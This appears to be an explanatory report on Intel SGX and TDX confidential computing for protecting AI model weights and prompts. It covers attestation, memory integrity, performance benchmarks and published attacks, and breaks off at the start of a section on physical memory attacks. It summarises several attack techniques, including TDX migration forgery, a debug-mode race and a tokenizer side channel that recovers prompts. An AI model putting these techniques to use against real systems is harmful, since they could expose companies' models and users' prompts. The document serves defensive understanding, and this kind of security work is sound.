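# Intel SGX and TDX: confidential computing for protecting AI models and data

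## How SGX and TDX protect a program from the machine's owner

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are security features in Intel's Xeon server processors. Both hide a running program's code and data from everyone else with access to the computer, including the company that owns it. SGX dates from 2015 and isolates a single application or part of one. TDX reached cloud customers in 2023 and isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies usually run many virtual machines on one physical server. In October 2026, Intel announced that it will retire SGX and build on TDX.

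AI developers can use these features to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Ordinary encryption protects them on a disk and across a network, but the processor can only run the model if the weights are decrypted in memory, along with users' prompts. On a normal rented server, anyone who controls the hypervisor (the software the cloud operator uses to create and manage virtual machines) can read that memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, describes this as the gap left by encryption at rest and in motion, and includes proprietary models among the property at risk.

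In confidential computing, the processor isolates data while it is being processed, in a way that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to bypass. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. In SGX the TEE is an enclave, a protected region of memory that belongs to one application, while in TDX it is a trust domain, a protected virtual machine.

### What each technology asks the user to trust

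Every TEE still requires trust in its trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the hypervisor and, in effect, the operator's staff. SGX and TDX both remove these from the TCB, but the amount of code that remains in it is very different for each.

With SGX, a developer places the sensitive part of an application in an enclave. The processor blocks code outside the enclave, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory, and encrypts the contents whenever they leave the chip. The user has to trust the processor and its built-in firmware, a few small enclaves that Intel supplies, and the code in the enclave itself. Intel has marketed this as the "smallest trust boundary" in confidential computing. SGX requires extra work from the developer,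 who must either split the application in two or wrap it in a compatibility layer. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) mentions several such layers, including Graphene, which runs unmodified programs inside enclaves.

TDX protects a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain, so existing software can run inside it with little change. A hypervisor normally manages a virtual machine's memory, but TDX has to protect the virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel therefore gave this job to the TDX Module, a program that Intel writes and signs and that runs in its own processor mode. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time a trust domain gets, but it has to call the module to carry out the changes. The module controls the tables that record where the trust domain's private memory is physically located. When a trust domain pauses, the module saves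 the processor's registers to encrypted memory and wipes them before the hypervisor takes over again. Each trust domain also gets its own memory encryption key, which the processor generates and never exposes to software.

The TCB of a trust domain is large. Cheng and colleagues include the processor and its virtualization and encryption features, the TDX Module and the programs that load it, the SGX enclaves that Intel uses for signing reports, and everything the customer runs inside the virtual machine, including a full operating system. Intel publishes the module's source code, but customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed is the version they read. With both SGX and TDX, Intel designs the chip, signs the critical software and issues the certificates, so customers cannot use either technology without trusting Intel.

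### A worked example: releasing the key to a model

Isolation alone does little for a remote customer, who cannot see whether the operator has turned it on. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed report that shows which code a TEE is running and on what hardware. The report identifies the code by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if even one bit of the code changes.

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a TDX server in a cloud it does not trust. The attestation steps below follow Intel's white paper on TDX.

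1. The company encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own. It also prepares the virtual machine's software and works out which measurement this software should produce.
2. The cloud's hypervisor asks the TDX Module to create a trust domain and supplies the initial contents page by page. The module adds each page to a running hash. Code that loads later goes into further measurement registers. The operator could slip in a doctored program here, but the measurement would no longer match.
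3. The program inside the trust domain generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a report that contains the public key.
4. The processor produces the report, with the measurements, the public key and the version numbers of the firmware and the TDX Module. It attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. Only software on the same physical machine can check this MAC, so the report is of no use to the company yet.
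5. The hypervisor passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave on the same server. This enclave checks the MAC and signs the report with its attestation key. A chain of certificates connects that key to Intel. Anyone who obtained a copy of the attestation key could forge reports, which makes it one of the most valuable secrets on the machine.
6. The company receives the signed report. It verifies the signature and the certificates, consults Intel's list of revoked certificates, and confirms that the firmware is up to date, that debugging is off and that the measurement equals the value from step 1.
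7. If everything matches, the company encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it. The private key exists only inside the trust domain, so the operator can carry the message but cannot open it. The program recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to serve the model.

The order matters because the cloud holds only ciphertext until step 7, so if a check fails, the company loses only some time. Cloud companies sell this arrangement as a standard feature. For example, Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks*, from November 2026, describes attestation-based key release for disks attached to confidential virtual machines on Azure. Before sending a prompt, a user who wants to know what will happen to it can demand the same kind of report.

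A valid report identifies the software and confirms that the processor is genuine, but it does not show the company where the server is. Attackers can exploit this weakness to divert a connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Intel has begun to address a related problem. Its December 2025 documentation describes a "Platform Ownership Endorsement" that lets remote parties establish who physically controls a server.

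### Threats outside the design

Intel's white paper describes two kinds of adversary. The first controls the system software, for example as an administrator or through a malicious hypervisor or tampered boot firmware. The second has physical access to the machine, like a technician who taps the wires between processor and memory. TDX aims to protect broadly against software attacks, but Intel claims only better defences against "a limited set of techniques" that rely on physical access.

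TDX is not designed to prevent denial of service. The hypervisor allocates memory and processor time, so the operator can starve a trust domain or shut it down at will. This is acceptable to an owner who wants to keep model weights secret, since stopping the trust domain doesn't reveal them. It is a more serious limit for anyone who needs a program to keep running against the operator's wishes.

Bugs in the protected code are the customer's own problem. Attestation establishes which program is running, and a program with a hole in it produces a perfectly valid measurement. If a crafted prompt can make the serving software send out parts of its memory, the weights leave through the front door. Cheng and colleagues add that the operator can manipulate much of what a trust domain receives from outside, such as device data, the time and even the source of randomness, so the software inside has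 to treat all of it as hostile. Data that goes out to a disk, a network card or a graphics processor passes through shared memory, which the first version of TDX does not protect. The program has to encrypt it first. (An extension called TDX Connect is meant to bring devices inside the boundary.)

Side channels are a subtler gap. They are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses, from which an observer can work out secrets. Memory encryption does not prevent these leaks, because the chip computes on unencrypted data and the computation still leaves traces. The TDX Module removes a few of these channels by clearing some shared processor state when it switches between trust domains. But Cheng and colleagues place timing analysis, power analysis and deliberately induced hardware faults outside the threat model.

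That leaves physical attacks on memory. Encryption defeats the simplest, the cold-boot attack, in which someone chills the memory chips so that they keep their contents and reads them on another machine. A harder attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board installed between the processor and memory that records or alters the traffic. How well the protection withstands an interposer depends on a choice Intel made when it moved SGX from PCs to large servers.

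### Why more memory meant giving up freshness

The first SGX processors reserved at most 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves, of which programs could use about 93. For every 64-byte block in this memory, the processor kept a message authentication code (MAC), which exposed tampering, and a counter that increased with each write. An attacker might also restore old counters, so further counters protected the first ones, forming a tree whose root never left the chip. If someone recorded an old block with its MAC and counter and later put all three back, they would no longer match the next level of the tree. Security engineers use the term freshness for the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written.

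The tree took up roughly a quarter of the reserved memory, and a single read could trigger several more to check the counters. This overhead hardly mattered for the early uses of SGX. Intel says customers at first mainly protected "hyper-sensitive data such as encryption keys", and a key fits in a few dozen bytes.

Even a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, does not fit. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 14 gigabytes, some 150 times the 93 megabytes of usable space. The operating system could swap encrypted pages in and out of the reserved area, but a typical model of this size reads nearly all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so the system would have to swap in almost the whole 14 gigabytes each time.

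Server SGX dropped the tree, and the protected area grew to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor. Server SGX and TDX now share a scheme in which an engine in the memory controller encrypts everything that leaves the chip, with one key for SGX memory and separate keys for trust domains (Intel, 2025). The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block that an attacker copies to another address decrypts to nonsense. But if the attacker puts an old block back at its original address, it decrypts correctly, and without counters the processor can't detect that the contents are stale. According to Intel's TDX white paper, TDX "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks". Researchers have since built attacks that exploit this omission.

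TDX comes in two variants that differ in how they detect tampering, and people easily mistake the stronger one for a cure.

In logical integrity mode, each 64-byte line of memory has one extra bit that marks whether the line belongs to a trust domain. If the hypervisor tries to read a trust domain's line, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern, so the hypervisor cannot study the ciphertext. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the bit changes, and the trust domain's next read of that line fails and ends its execution. This protects against software reads and writes, but a person with direct access to the memory chips can set the bit to either value. The mode also doesn't detect Rowhammer attacks, in which rapid repeated accesses to one row of memory flip bits in neighboring rows.

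Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC to every line. The MAC covers the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, and the ownership bit. An attacker who changes a line without the key has about a 1 in 268 million (2^28) chance of producing a valid MAC, and a wrong guess terminates the trust domain. The MACs occupy space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, so turning the mode on sacrifices some reliability. Intel notes that not every platform supports all types of protection. Customers can check which mode is active in the certificates behind the attestation report.

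But the MAC contains no counter either, so the processor still accepts an old line paired with its old MAC. Cheng and colleagues write that this mode prevents someone with physical access from tampering with memory, but that is true only with their caveat that TDX has no defence against physical rollback. Cryptographic integrity makes it very hard to forge new contents, but an attacker can still restore old contents in both modes.

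### From SGX to TDX

SGX first appeared in 2015, in Intel's sixth generation of Core processors for PCs. It never became a mass-market feature on PCs because integrating it took skill, memory was limited, and, as CanaryBit's *Intel SGX vs TDX* recounts, researchers found dozens of vulnerabilities after its release. Intel later dropped SGX from its consumer line. In the blog post explaining that decision, Intel said its Xeon server chips were "full steam ahead" with the technology. SGX had by then reached the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, which in 2021 allowed mainstream servers with several processors to run enclaves for the first time. Intel also said on a support page that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on those chips.

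TDX followed with the fourth Xeon generation in early 2023, but availability was limited at first. An Intel slide deck (Intel, 2024) lists previews on selected machines through four leading cloud providers and dates general availability to the fifth generation.

On 9 October 2026 Intel reversed its position on SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Diamond Rapids, the upcoming Xeon generation, will be the last to include SGX, and that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reports that Diamond Rapids is due in 2027. Owners of SGX systems therefore have several years to move, but systems they design now for long-term use should probably not depend on SGX enclaves.

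Intel seems to be retiring SGX in favour of TDX mainly for the convenience of cloud customers. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* (The End of the SGX Era), notes that SGX requires adapting each application to enclaves, which is bearable for a small critical component but burdensome across thousands of virtual servers. *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the retirement as an implicit admission that Intel's rival AMD, whose equivalent technology has protected whole virtual machines from the start, made the better choice for hosting companies. However, an organisation that uses SGX to verify one small program will, as Antipov observes, have to rethink its design around a virtual machine that contains an entire operating system.

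Retiring SGX also means Intel must replace part of TDX, because the quoting enclave that signs TDX attestation reports is an SGX enclave. Diamond Rapids still has SGX and can keep using that enclave, but the generation after it cannot. The most likely replacement is described in a draft specification for a "TDX Module Extension for Quoting", which Intel's TDX documentation has listed since at least February 2026. The name suggests that signing will move into an extension of the TDX Module, but the specification is still under community review and Intel may change it.

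## Running AI models inside SGX and TDX: designs, measured costs and deployments

Intel markets SGX and TDX to AI customers under the name "Confidential AI". In a white paper, Intel claims that the two technologies protect data and models "throughout the AI workflow". The threats it lists include theft of data and models, model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training set.

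The claim is strongest for theft, because isolation stops the operator from reading weights and prompts out of memory. But model inversion works through ordinary queries, which a TEE allows. Intel proposes a trusted program that limits suspicious queries, though a company could also run such a program on a normal server. A TEE can prevent an administrator from altering training data during processing, but it will still process data that was poisoned beforehand.

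What protection against theft costs depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Running the whole model on the processor

The simplest design keeps the model in main memory and runs it entirely on the Xeon processor, inside an enclave or a trust domain. Intel recommends this for small models. Its recent Xeons have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that speed up the matrix arithmetic in neural networks.

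In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested the design with Meta's Llama 2 on a server with two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors, using 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers. On one processor, SGX had an overhead of 4.80–6.15% and TDX 5.51–10.68%, compared with the same machine without protection. SGX had less overhead because its enclaves run directly on the host's operating system, while TDX needs a virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine with no security features added 1.82–5.38% overhead. Five other small models had overheads of 3.1–13.1%.

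Overhead was much higher when the model was spread over both processors, at 12.11–23.81% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX. This was partly because the hardware encrypts traffic between the processors. For SGX, memory placement was the larger problem. Each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's, but SGX presents all memory as a single pool, so the system may put everything next to one processor. TDX also did not follow the researchers' instructions about placement. Even on one processor, a setting that divides its memory into zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so the researchers turned it off.

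This limits the design to fairly small models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not fit in one processor's share of memory, and on two processors it took longer than the target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly human reading speed. For light traffic, the processor can be cheaper than a GPU (a graphics processor, the chip that runs most large AI models). At Google Cloud's prices, generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential GPU as on a Xeon with TDX. When the server handled 128 requests at a time, the Xeon was no longer cheaper. Intel supported this research and supplied hardware.

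### Splitting the model between an enclave and a GPU

Early SGX enclaves were too small for most models, so researchers looked for ways to use a GPU without trusting it. In Slalom, a 2018 system, the enclave controls execution and sends the linear layers to an unprotected GPU. These layers are matrix multiplications and account for most of the computation.

Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. The enclave adds a random mask *r* and sends *x* + *r* to the GPU, which returns *W*(*x* + *r*), or *Wx* + *Wr*. The enclave has calculated *Wr* in advance and subtracts it to get *Wx*. The arithmetic is modular, so the masked input looks like random noise. To detect wrong answers, the enclave multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to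 pass.

The mask protects the user's data, but the GPU needs *W* unencrypted. Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in such matrices, so whoever controls the GPU could copy almost the entire model. A developer could keep a few valuable layers in the enclave, but this helps less if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because an attacker can take the missing layers from the public version and retrain them. Chrapek and colleagues note that most earlier designs put only part of the model in a TEE, accepting weaker security for speed. Developers using GPUs with built-in TEEs no longer need to make that trade-off.

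### Joining a trust domain to a confidential GPU

NVIDIA's H100 GPU and its successors can isolate their memory and produce their own attestation reports. When one is paired with a TDX trust domain, the trust domain runs the serving software, which collects users' requests and passes them to the model, and the GPU holds the weights and does the arithmetic. The customer checks one attestation report for the trust domain and another for the GPU before releasing the key to the weights.

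Moving data between the CPU and the GPU is the difficult part. Each transfer has to be encrypted and pass through an area of shared memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way, and commands to the GPU are also encrypted.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured the effect of confidential mode on NVIDIA's B300. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55.48 to 11.26 gigabytes per second. Serving software normally hides transfer time by copying data while it does other work, but in confidential mode the program had to wait for each of these copies to finish.

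TDX Connect, Intel's remedy, removes the need for a bounce buffer. Once the trust domain has verified the device through attestation, the device can read and write the trust domain's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. Intel's AnandP writes in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that many Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, but that the operating system and the device must support it too. The post mentions NVIDIA's plans to support it on its Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, and Microsoft's plans to support it in Azure. SecurityWeek noted that neither company gave a date.

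As of mid-2026, NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect on its confidential GPUs, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The clearest progress since then involves a network device rather than a GPU. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (November 2026) describes a demonstration on Xeon 6 servers in which the device exchanged data with a confidential virtual machine at up to 400 gigabits per second, without bounce buffers. The demonstration used the same industry protocol that a trusted GPU connection would need.

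### What the GPU benchmarks found

Four studies from 2026 compare GPUs in confidential mode under TDX with the same type of hardware in normal mode. Two are the tests by Yin and Wang and by Schambach and colleagues. The other two are *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid). The last column of the table converts each performance loss into the amount of hardware needed for the same output.

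| Study | GPU | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | 1.18× |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | 1.21× |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 64 requests at a time | 35.0–62.8% (base unclear) | – |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% | 1.15× |
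| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% | 1.38× |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34.4–38.9% | 1.52–1.64× |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | 2.8–3.6% | 1.03–1.04× |

Wang and colleagues report H100 throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they calculate these as a share of the confidential throughput, not the normal throughput. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, throughput fell from 993.80 to 820.31 tokens per second, a drop of 17.5%. Someone who read the 21.1% gap as a drop would plan for 1.27 times the hardware (1/(1 − 0.211)), when 1.21 times is enough. The base for Schambach and colleagues' percentages is unclear, so they don't translate reliably into capacity.

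Wang and colleagues also found that the first token took 22–28% longer to arrive with protection. This probably reflects an overloaded server more than normal service. They sent Mistral-7B 10 requests per second, but in a separate test the same setup completed only about 1.5 per second. The average wait was 280 seconds even without protection, so requests must have spent most of that time in a queue.

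The spread from 3% to nearly 39% comes largely from software. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per token, this made the GPU 2.41 times slower. When they recorded the commands as one bundle and sent it in one step, the slowdown fell to 1.04 times. They also applied NVIDIA patches that let the serving software keep working while it waits for results. With these, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

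Yin and Wang also place the slowdown between the processor and the GPU, but they attribute it to a different operation. In one test, they traced almost all of it to 1,138 small copies, each 44 times slower than normal, and ruled out sending commands as the cause. The two teams used different models and software versions, so both could be right about their own setups. Both recovered much of the lost speed by changing how the software waits for copies. Yin and Wang changed one setting, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

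The loss also depends on the workload. At a light load of about 1.2 requests per second, the B300 lost only 1.1%, since the connection was idle most of the time. With several GPUs, the hardware must also encrypt the traffic between them, most of which occurs while the model processes the prompt. The eight-GPU server therefore lost about 14% when answers were 256 tokens long but about 1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. During training, GPUs exchange data constantly, and Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10–13%.

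Faster GPUs don't solve the problem, because they shorten the computation but not the transfers. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300, which is a faster GPU. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard method took 287 seconds on both GPUs, but a loader they designed for confidential mode cut this to under 9 seconds.

None of these tests measured the overhead of confidential mode when serving a frontier model at full scale. The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, ran on a single server. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token, while the biggest current models have up to a few trillion. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues report averages and medians, so their results don't show how much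 longer the slowest requests took.

Some of the authors also have a stake in the results. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang at Phala Network, and two of the four EnclaveX authors at Scontain, whose software EnclaveX builds on. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, which belongs to Mozilla. Asad and Grunseid's low figures are fairly credible, because they ran both modes on the same machine and published the poor results with standard software. A customer who installs that standard software is likely to lose more than 3%.

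### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

A secure service needs more than a fast connection to the GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out what else a developer needs to serve a model without exposing weights or prompts to the cloud provider. It is a reference design and does not report a deployment on Intel hardware. It names SGX and TDX as possible foundations, but most of its detailed examples use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

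The design has three components:

- **The inference service** is a program inside a TEE that decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers requests. Ordinary programs outside the TEE start it and relay its encrypted traffic. The program itself contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect it, and the same program can load different models.
- **The provisioning procedure** encrypts the finished weights and puts the decryption key in a key management system, which releases it only after attestation.
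- **The build environment** turns the source code into the program that runs in the TEE. An attacker who controls it could insert code that leaks the weights, and the resulting program would still pass attestation if the developer approved its measurement. The paper therefore recommends builds that other parties can repeat and compare bit for bit.

Much of the security of the weights depends on where the key management system runs. The cloud provider's own system is the most convenient, but it gives the provider access to the key, along with anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account. An intruder could decrypt the weights by making one edit to the access policy, without touching the TEE. A developer can avoid this by running the system on its own machines, but it must build the system securely, verify attestation reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside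 network. The paper's remaining option is to run key management inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. This is also hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

The paper divides the risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks come with the technology the developer buys, such as a flaw in the processor's isolation, a stolen attestation key or tampered hardware from a supplier. The developer can do little about these beyond installing patches quickly and looking for flaws itself. Introduced risks come from the developer's own work, such as a bug in the serving program, a debug mode left on, an overly generous access policy or old software. For example, if the key management system still accepts a retired version with a known vulnerability, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key and exploit the vulnerability.

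Many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that TDX does not stop a Kubernetes administrator from opening a command line inside a running trust domain, because the request arrives through a channel that the virtual machine accepts. Their system, EnclaveX, measures each application separately and gives keys only to approved ones. It also disables the functions that an administrator could use to dump the application's memory. This restores some of SGX's application-level isolation, but the guest operating system enforces it, so customers have to trust that operating system. EnclaveX did not measurably slow the model down, and it added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation process that already took 1.16 seconds.

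### Protecting training data: the brain tumour study

Hospitals often cannot send patient data to a shared server, even an encrypted one. In 2022, Intel Labs and the University of Pennsylvania published a study in which 71 sites around the world trained a model to outline brain tumours in scans. They used federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns an improved model for the next round.

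Federated learning kept the scans in the hospitals, and it would have done so without SGX. Model updates can reveal something about the scans used to compute them, and an enclave on the central server could hide the updates from the server's operator. An enclave at a hospital could show that the agreed training program ran there and keep local staff from copying the model. These protections are useful, but the study's main result, a more accurate model, would be the same without them. The study is good evidence for federated learning but provides very little evidence about how well SGX protects training data.

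### What customers can use now

Customers can already rent TDX machines with GPUs. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential Kubernetes machines with H100 GPUs as generally available, and Confidential Space, a related service for sharing sensitive data, as a preview on the same GPUs. Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark on a rented Google machine with TDX and one H100, so the product works outside Google's own demonstrations. A confidential GPU can also be attached to an AMD processor, as was the H100 that Chrapek and colleagues rented from Microsoft.

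Systems with several GPUs are at an earlier stage. NVIDIA's release notes list support for assigning eight H100-generation GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, on Intel or AMD processors. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang ran two protected customers at once, each with its own pair of GPUs, and measured 510 gigabytes per second between the GPUs in a pair. But the cloud operator's software still controls how traffic moves between GPUs, and attestation does not cover that software. A customer with several GPUs therefore has to trust the operator more than a customer with one does.

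Intel's white paper also names companies that sell confidential AI products. Fortanix combines TDX with its own data platform, and EQTY Lab uses TDX to enforce rules on how customers share data. Privatemode runs models such as Llama 3 in a TEE, though Intel does not say whether that TEE is TDX. Intel gives no figures on how many customers use these products or how they perform. None of Intel's examples is a frontier AI developer using TDX to protect the weights of its own leading model.

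## What attack research has broken, and what that means for AI workloads

Researchers have broken SGX repeatedly since 2018, and TDX several times since its release. How much an attack matters to an AI developer depends largely on the access it requires. Some attacks use only software, so a rogue administrator or an intruder in the hypervisor could carry them out remotely. Others require someone to open the server and attach a device to its memory.

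### Software attacks on SGX

Five attacks on SGX between 2018 and 2023 show the range of what can go wrong inside a processor.

| Attack | What failed | What leaked | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | The processor computed ahead with enclave data it should have blocked | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Processor updates, then redesigned chips |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Software could lower the chip's voltage until an enclave miscalculated | Encryption keys, which researchers worked out from the wrong results | An update that locks the voltage controls |
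| SGAxe (2020) | Data leaving the processor's cache lingered in an internal buffer | Attestation keys | Processor updates and new keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Reading certain processor registers returned leftover data | Enclave data, including attestation keys | Updates to processors and SGX software |
| Downfall (2023) | An instruction that gathers scattered data exposed a shared buffer | Data from other programs, including enclaves | An update that slowed some programs by up to half |

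In all five cases the flaw was in the processor, so careful programming inside the enclave gave little protection. The leaks of attestation keys were the most serious because they let attackers forge reports. SGAxe extracted such a key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully trusted. ÆPIC Leak and Downfall also affected the Xeon generation that brought SGX to mainstream servers in 2021.

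### Flaws in the TDX Module

The TDX Module can have bugs like any other program, and Intel has opened it to outside reviewers three times. Google (2023) examined 81 possible lines of attack on the first version and confirmed ten security problems. The code was still pre-release, so Intel could fix the problems before customers depended on the product (Google Project Zero, 2023).

The two later reviews covered version 1.5, which introduced live migration. Live migration lets a cloud operator move a running trust domain to another server without shutting it down. Both reviews found serious flaws in this feature.

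Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, described six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's core security guarantee by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take full control of the TDX module. One forgery exploited a circular dependency in how TDX migrates trust domains. During a migration, a helper trust domain holds the keys that protect the data in transit, including the measurement of the trust domain being moved. The customer relies on attestation data to identify the helper, but during the move only the helper protects that data. A hypervisor that supplied its own helper could therefore move a malicious trust domain and give it the measurement of a legitimate one. The malicious trust domain would then pass the customer's checks and receive the customer's secrets. The attack required no second server and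 no physical access. Hania and colleagues scored it 6.0 out of 10, a "medium" severity, but a company that releases its model key on the basis of an attestation report would have lost its model to such an attack. Intel fixed the flaw by preventing migrations from overwriting the helper's identity.

Google's second review of TDX, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), reported five vulnerabilities. Four leaked memory belonging to the TDX Module. The fifth gave the hypervisor full control of a trust domain by switching on its debug mode, which lets the host read everything in the trust domain. The module checked the debug setting only once during import, so the hypervisor could interrupt the import after the check, change the setting through another function and then let the import continue.

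A customer who followed every attestation step correctly could still have been attacked. SecurityWeek noted that a migration can take place at any time, so a malicious host could wait to attack until attestation was over and the secrets were in memory. Customers could protect themselves by refusing trust domains that allow migration, since the attestation report shows this setting. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its own customers.

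Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, giving reviewers and attackers more places to find flaws. An Intel advisory on the module describes another flaw, CVE-2026-20885, with a severity of 7.0 out of 10.

The customer's own operating system can also be the weak point. In 2024, *HECKLER*, by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, showed that a hypervisor could break into confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD chips by sending them interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and attend to an event. The operating system inside responded to these interrupts as it would on an ordinary machine, where it can trust their source.

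### How Intel restores trust after a flaw

A software fix protects a customer only if the operator installs it, and the operator may be the adversary. Intel addresses this with a procedure called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. Each part of the TCB has a security version number, which appears in the attestation report. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it raises the number and publishes new reference data, so reports from unpatched machines show up as out of date. The processor also derives some of its keys from these numbers, so a patched machine gets new keys, and a key stolen earlier remains tied to the old version.

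Intel shipped fixes for the flaws in Google's second review between September and December 2025, but scheduled the TCB recovery to begin only after public disclosure on 10 February 2026. An unpatched machine could therefore pass as up to date for roughly two to five months after its fix became available, in addition to the time before the fix existed. Intel presumably waits to avoid revealing a flaw before operators have patched it. That is sensible if the operators are honest, but it gives a dishonest operator several months to exploit the flaw.

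The recovery also does not take effect automatically. A report from an outdated machine still has a valid signature, and a key server that accepts the "out of date" label will release the key. Swidowski and colleagues stress that customers can have a third party do the checking but remain responsible for the decision to trust the machine.

### Side channels that expose prompts and weights

An attacker learns much more from a side channel by pausing the protected program after each instruction, a technique called single-stepping. The TDX Module tries to detect this, but *TDXdown* (2024) evaded the detection and recovered a signing key from a cryptographic library. Intel strengthened the defence in version 1.5.06, which stopped every single-stepping attack then known. A year later, *TDXploit* defeated the new defence by learning to predict its behaviour. It single-stepped with an accuracy above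 99.99%, higher than it achieved with no defence in place.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used side channels to recover prompts sent to language models inside a trust domain. A tokenizer converts each prompt into numbers by looking up pieces of the text in a table, so the parts of the table it reads depend on the prompt. The host cannot read the trust domain's memory, but it can observe which parts are in use by measuring small timing differences and by temporarily blocking pages to see which ones the trust domain requests. From a single recording, the attack reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3.

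The attack worked on all three Xeon generations tested. A confidential GPU does not prevent it, because tokenization usually runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. The test machines were quieter than a commercial service, though, with one virtual CPU per trust domain and fixed clock speeds. A server that handles many prompts at once would probably produce noisier recordings.

Intel replied in its notice *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks if developers follow its guidelines. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every prompt, and it added little time compared with running the model. Each AI company has to adopt this remedy itself. The researchers notified Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in November 2025.

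Recordings of memory accesses threaten prompts more than weights. A typical model reads its weight matrices in the same order whatever values they contain, so the order reveals little about those values. HyperTheft (2024) instead recovered weights from the encrypted memory itself. If the same data always encrypts to the same ciphertext, an observer can learn about the data from how the ciphertext changes and repeats. HyperTheft tested AMD chips, on which the hypervisor could read a protected virtual machine's ciphertext. TDX prevents that attack by hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory wires can still read it.

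### Physical attacks on memory

Since October 2025, four attacks have reduced the cost of a set-up for observing memory traffic to between $50 and $1,000. Earlier research had put it at about $170,000, and for years engineers could dismiss such devices as too expensive. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in the encryption that server SGX and TDX share.

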